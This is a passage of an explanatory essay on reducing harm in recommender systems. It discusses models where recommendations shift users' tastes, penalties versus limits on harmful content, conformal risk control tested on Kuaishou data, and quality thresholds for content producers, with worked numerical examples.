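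### Recommendations that change tastes

Both of these models treat people's preferences as fixed. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), three of whom worked at Meta, drop this assumption in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*. The recommender in their model never shows harmful content, but its recommendations can still lead users to look for it elsewhere. For example, a girl who is shown only harmless diet videos may become so interested in dieting that she searches for extreme ones.

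At each step of the model, the user either clicks a recommended item or ignores the recommendations and chooses freely from everything available, including harmful items. The better the recommendations match the user's tastes, the more likely a click. The recommender maximises

C − λ × H

where C is the probability of a click, H is the probability that the user chooses something harmful and λ is the weight on harm.

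If tastes are fixed, this penalty has no effect. Users can reach harmful items only when they don't click a recommendation, so H = (1 − C) × r, where r is the share of free choices that are harmful. The objective then becomes (1 + λr) × C − λr. This always increases with C, so the recommender should maximise clicks whatever the value of λ. For instance, if r is 10%, recommendations clicked 80% of the time leave a 2% chance of a harmful choice, while those clicked 70% of the time leave a 3% chance.

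Chee and colleagues then let tastes move towards whatever the user has just consumed:

new taste = β × inherent taste + α × item + (1 − α − β) × current taste

In the model, tastes and items are lists of numbers, but a single scale from 0 (calm) to 1 (extreme) is enough to show the effect. Suppose a user's inherent and current taste are both 0.2, and the user keeps watching videos at 0.6. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.15, the values used in the tests, the user's taste rises to 0.40, then 0.47, and settles at about 0.51.

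The share r now depends on what the platform recommends. Suppose sensational videos attract clicks 80% of the time but eventually raise r to 30%, while milder ones attract clicks 75% of the time and leave r at 10%. The chance of a harmful choice is 6% with the sensational videos and 2.5% with the milder ones. The penalty now makes a difference, and the milder videos score higher if λ is above about 1.4.

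### Finding recommendations that account for the change

A common way to solve such problems is to alternate between finding the best recommendations for the user's current taste and calculating how those recommendations will change it. But the first step treats the taste as fixed, so the penalty again has no effect. Chee and colleagues prove that the result can be worse than the best solution by any amount.

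The proposed method considers both steps together. For each small change in the recommendations, it calculates the immediate effect on clicks and harm, and the effect of the new taste that the change will eventually produce. It then adjusts the recommendations in the direction that improves the objective most. The method may stop at a solution that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall.

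Chee and colleagues tested this with film ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence or profanity. For each of five genres, they simulated 100 users choosing among 100 films. The table gives the results for two genres, with a weight of 100 on harm.

| Method | Science fiction: clicks | Science fiction: harmful choices | Fantasy: clicks | Fantasy: harmful choices |
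|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | 38.5% | 12.9% | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Treating tastes as fixed | 74.9% | 5.4% | 60.3% | 4.0% |
| Alternating steps | 74.2% | 5.5% | 66.2% | 3.4% |
| New method | 81.2% | 3.7% | 64.9% | 3.4% |

In science fiction, the new method cut harmful choices by about a third compared with treating tastes as fixed, and users clicked more often. In fantasy, it hardly improved on the alternating steps, which attracted slightly more clicks. Chee and colleagues, however, write that their method did better on both measures in every genre. Their headline improvement of up to 77% is relative to random recommendations. Compared with treating tastes as fixed, the method improved their objective by 17% to 37%, depending on the genre.

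These users were simulated, and their tastes changed according to the same formula that the method used to plan its recommendations. A platform would have to estimate how its own users' tastes change, and a method built on the wrong formula could do worse than a simpler one. The test also can't show whether watching harmless films about violence makes real people look for more violent ones.

The model assumes, conveniently for platforms, that harm happens only when the user ignores the recommendations, so in the model keeping people in the feed always protects them. But a real feed contains harmful posts that the classifiers have missed, and spending time on it can itself be harmful, as the European Commission provisionally found in TikTok's case.

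### A penalty has a price and a limit doesn't

With a weight of 100, a rise of one percentage point in harmful choices lowers the score by more than any number of additional clicks can raise it. Platforms that rank by weighted sums use far smaller penalties relative to engagement, so enough extra engagement can outweigh the harm. The alternative is to set a limit on harm and maximise engagement within it. The two methods can give different results when engagement changes. Suppose a platform is choosing between three rankings and subtracts 6 points for each harmful view per 1,000 views.

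| Ranking | Engagement | Harmful views per 1,000 | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4 | 76 |
| B | 90 | 2 | 78 |
| C | 70 | 1 | 64 |

The platform chooses B. It would make the same choice if it instead maximised engagement with a limit of two harmful views per 1,000. If a new video format then raises ranking A's engagement to 120, A's score after the penalty becomes 96, so the platform switches to A and the number of harmful views doubles. With the limit, the platform would stay with B.

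In the original situation, any penalty between 5 and 20 points gives the same result as the limit. Once A has become more engaging, only penalties between 15 and 20 do. A platform that relies on a penalty therefore has to keep raising it as the feed becomes more engaging.

A limit has drawbacks too. It gives the platform no reason to go below two harmful views per 1,000, even if it could do so easily, whereas a penalty rewards every reduction. The platform can solve this by setting a limit and also penalising the harm that remains. A limit also doesn't correct a poor measure of harm.

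The choice of what to limit also matters. In its "bad for the world" experiment, Facebook limited the loss of sessions, whereas a limit on harm would have reversed the priorities. Regulators could use such limits too. For example, Ofcom's "low degree of prominence" could mean that at most one in 500 recommended videos falls into a certain category.

### Setting a limit with conformal risk control

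A platform can't know which posts a user will object to, so it has to set the limit using predictions. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal risk control to set it, a statistical method that works with any ranking model, even one whose predictions are inaccurate.

The ranking model gives every candidate video a score. The system drops all videos below a certain cut-off and recommends the best of the rest. To find the cut-off, it uses past data that it kept out of the model's training. For each possible cut-off, it calculates what share of the recommended videos users flagged as unwanted. It then chooses the lowest cut-off that satisfies

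(n × R + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ limit

where R is the average share of unwanted videos in the past data and n is the number of cases in those data. The additional 1 is a safety margin, as if one more case had turned out as badly as possible. With 999 cases and a limit of 2%, R may be at most about 1.9%. With 49 cases, R has to be zero, and with fewer no cut-off can guarantee 2%.

The guarantee is that the expected share of unwanted videos in future recommendations won't exceed the limit. It requires future cases to resemble the past ones, as they would if both came from the same source in random order. It also requires that a stricter cut-off never raises the share. This can fail when a stricter cut-off shortens the list, because one unwanted video is 5% of a list of 20 but 10% of a list of 10. De Toni and colleagues point to the simple solution of assigning each cut-off the highest share found at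 that cut-off or any stricter one.

Dropping videos can leave the list short or empty. If the model gives its highest score to a video that the user doesn't want, the system can remove it only by dropping everything else too. De Toni and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with videos the user has already watched for a certain time and not flagged. The guarantee holds only if users never flag these videos the second time.

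### Results on a Chinese video platform

De Toni and colleagues tested the method on data from the video platform Kuaishou, where users can press "Report" or "Do not recommend". Only about 29% of users in the original data pressed either button within a month. Of these users, more than 95% flagged at most one in 100 videos. People watched about the same proportion of a video whether they flagged it or not, so viewing time alone would not have shown which videos were unwanted. Kuaishou showed about 8% of the users who flagged videos ones they had already flagged.

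The experiment covered 5,657 users and lists of 20 videos. The method reduced unwanted videos by at least the target amount with all four scoring models. Dropping videos without replacing them made the lists much less relevant as the target became stricter. Replacing them with old videos kept the lists fuller and more relevant, but left fewer new videos in them. The system had to drop or replace every video to remove all the unwanted ones.

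The models trained on negative feedback needed more replacements than those that ignored it, probably because there were too few flags to learn from. When the researchers allowed any previously shown video that the user hadn't flagged as a replacement, the method missed its targets because some users flagged these videos the second time. Using only videos that the user had at least partly watched solved the problem.

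The guarantee holds only on average across users. A platform would meet a 2% limit on unwanted videos if they made up 1% of recommendations for 90% of its users and 11% for the other 10%. In the experiment, people who flagged many videos strongly influenced the cut-off, so the system removed more than necessary for everyone else. De Toni and colleagues suggest separate cut-offs for each user or group, but someone who has flagged only two or three videos provides too little data, and someone who is distressed but never flags anything provides none.

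The requirement that the future resemble the past is the hardest to meet in a real feed. Topics change, producers learn what the filter catches, and the filter itself changes which videos people see and can flag. Recalculating the cut-off often would help, but the guarantee doesn't cover the time between recalculations. The test avoided most of these problems because all its data came from the same month. The researchers know of no other public data with such detailed feedback. They hope the Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to data, will allow tests on other platforms.

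### Withholding recommendations from producers

Limits can also apply to the people who make the content. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) models producers who repeatedly decide how much effort to put into their next post. Better posts take more effort, and producers care more about the near future than the distant one. The platform learns from experience whose posts are good and gradually recommends those producers more often.

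With two standard learning methods, producers' effort eventually approaches zero. The methods give each new observation less and less influence, so a good post hardly improves its producer's chances of being recommended later. If the cost of a post is the square of its quality, the highest quality a producer might choose with one of these methods in round 10,000 is about a tenth of that in round 100.

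Hu and colleagues found that a simple threshold solves this problem. The platform permanently stops recommending a producer as soon as they publish anything below a certain quality. In the model, all producers then stay just above the threshold until the last round, when they have no future recommendations to lose.

If the threshold is too high, producers will accept exclusion rather than meet it. Suppose ten producers share the recommendations equally, each recommendation is worth 1, and producers value the next round 0.9 times as much as the current one. The chance of being recommended in the next round is then worth 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to each producer. A post of quality 0.3 takes effort worth 0.3² = 0.09, so 0.3 is the highest threshold that works. At a threshold of 0.4, each post would take effort worth 0.16, and producers would prefer exclusion.

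This threshold falls as the number of producers grows, because each has less to gain from staying. Hu and colleagues therefore propose another version, in which each producer has to satisfy a particular group of users and faces less competition for them. This makes users better off, especially when their tastes differ.

Both versions assume the platform sees the quality of every post without error, which is far from true of harm classifiers. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts and its errors are independent, 63% of harmless producers would lose their recommendations within 100 posts. The share would be 87% for producers whose dialect doubles the error rate. A real platform would need several strikes, temporary exclusions and appeals, all of which weaken the incentive. Facebook uses a milder version of the idea, ranking an account lower as its confirmed violations add up.

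The model also treats all effort as good for users, whereas Milli and colleagues' model treats it all as manipulation. Producers in a real feed can use effort to help users or to manipulate them. If the platform judges quality by comments, a strict threshold for exclusion will push producers to provoke more comments.

### Harm to someone other than the viewer

Apart from the community's well-being in the first model, these methods measure value and harm through the person viewing the feed. This makes the mathematics manageable but misses cases like the earlier example of the ridiculed pupil. Suppose that post appears in the feeds of all 25 members of the class, including the pupil, and each feed contains 20 posts. If only the pupil flags it, unwanted posts make up 5% of the pupil's feed and none of anybody else's. The average across the class is 0.2%, well within a limit of 1%, even though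 the whole class has seen the post.

A platform could instead count the post as harmful in all 25 feeds once someone credibly objects to it. The share would then be 5% in every feed, well above the limit. But organised campaigns could also use this rule to remove a post from everyone's feed, which a limit based on each viewer's own flags mostly prevents. None of the models includes both a victim who isn't the viewer and people who file false reports, so they can't show how a platform should balance the two risks.
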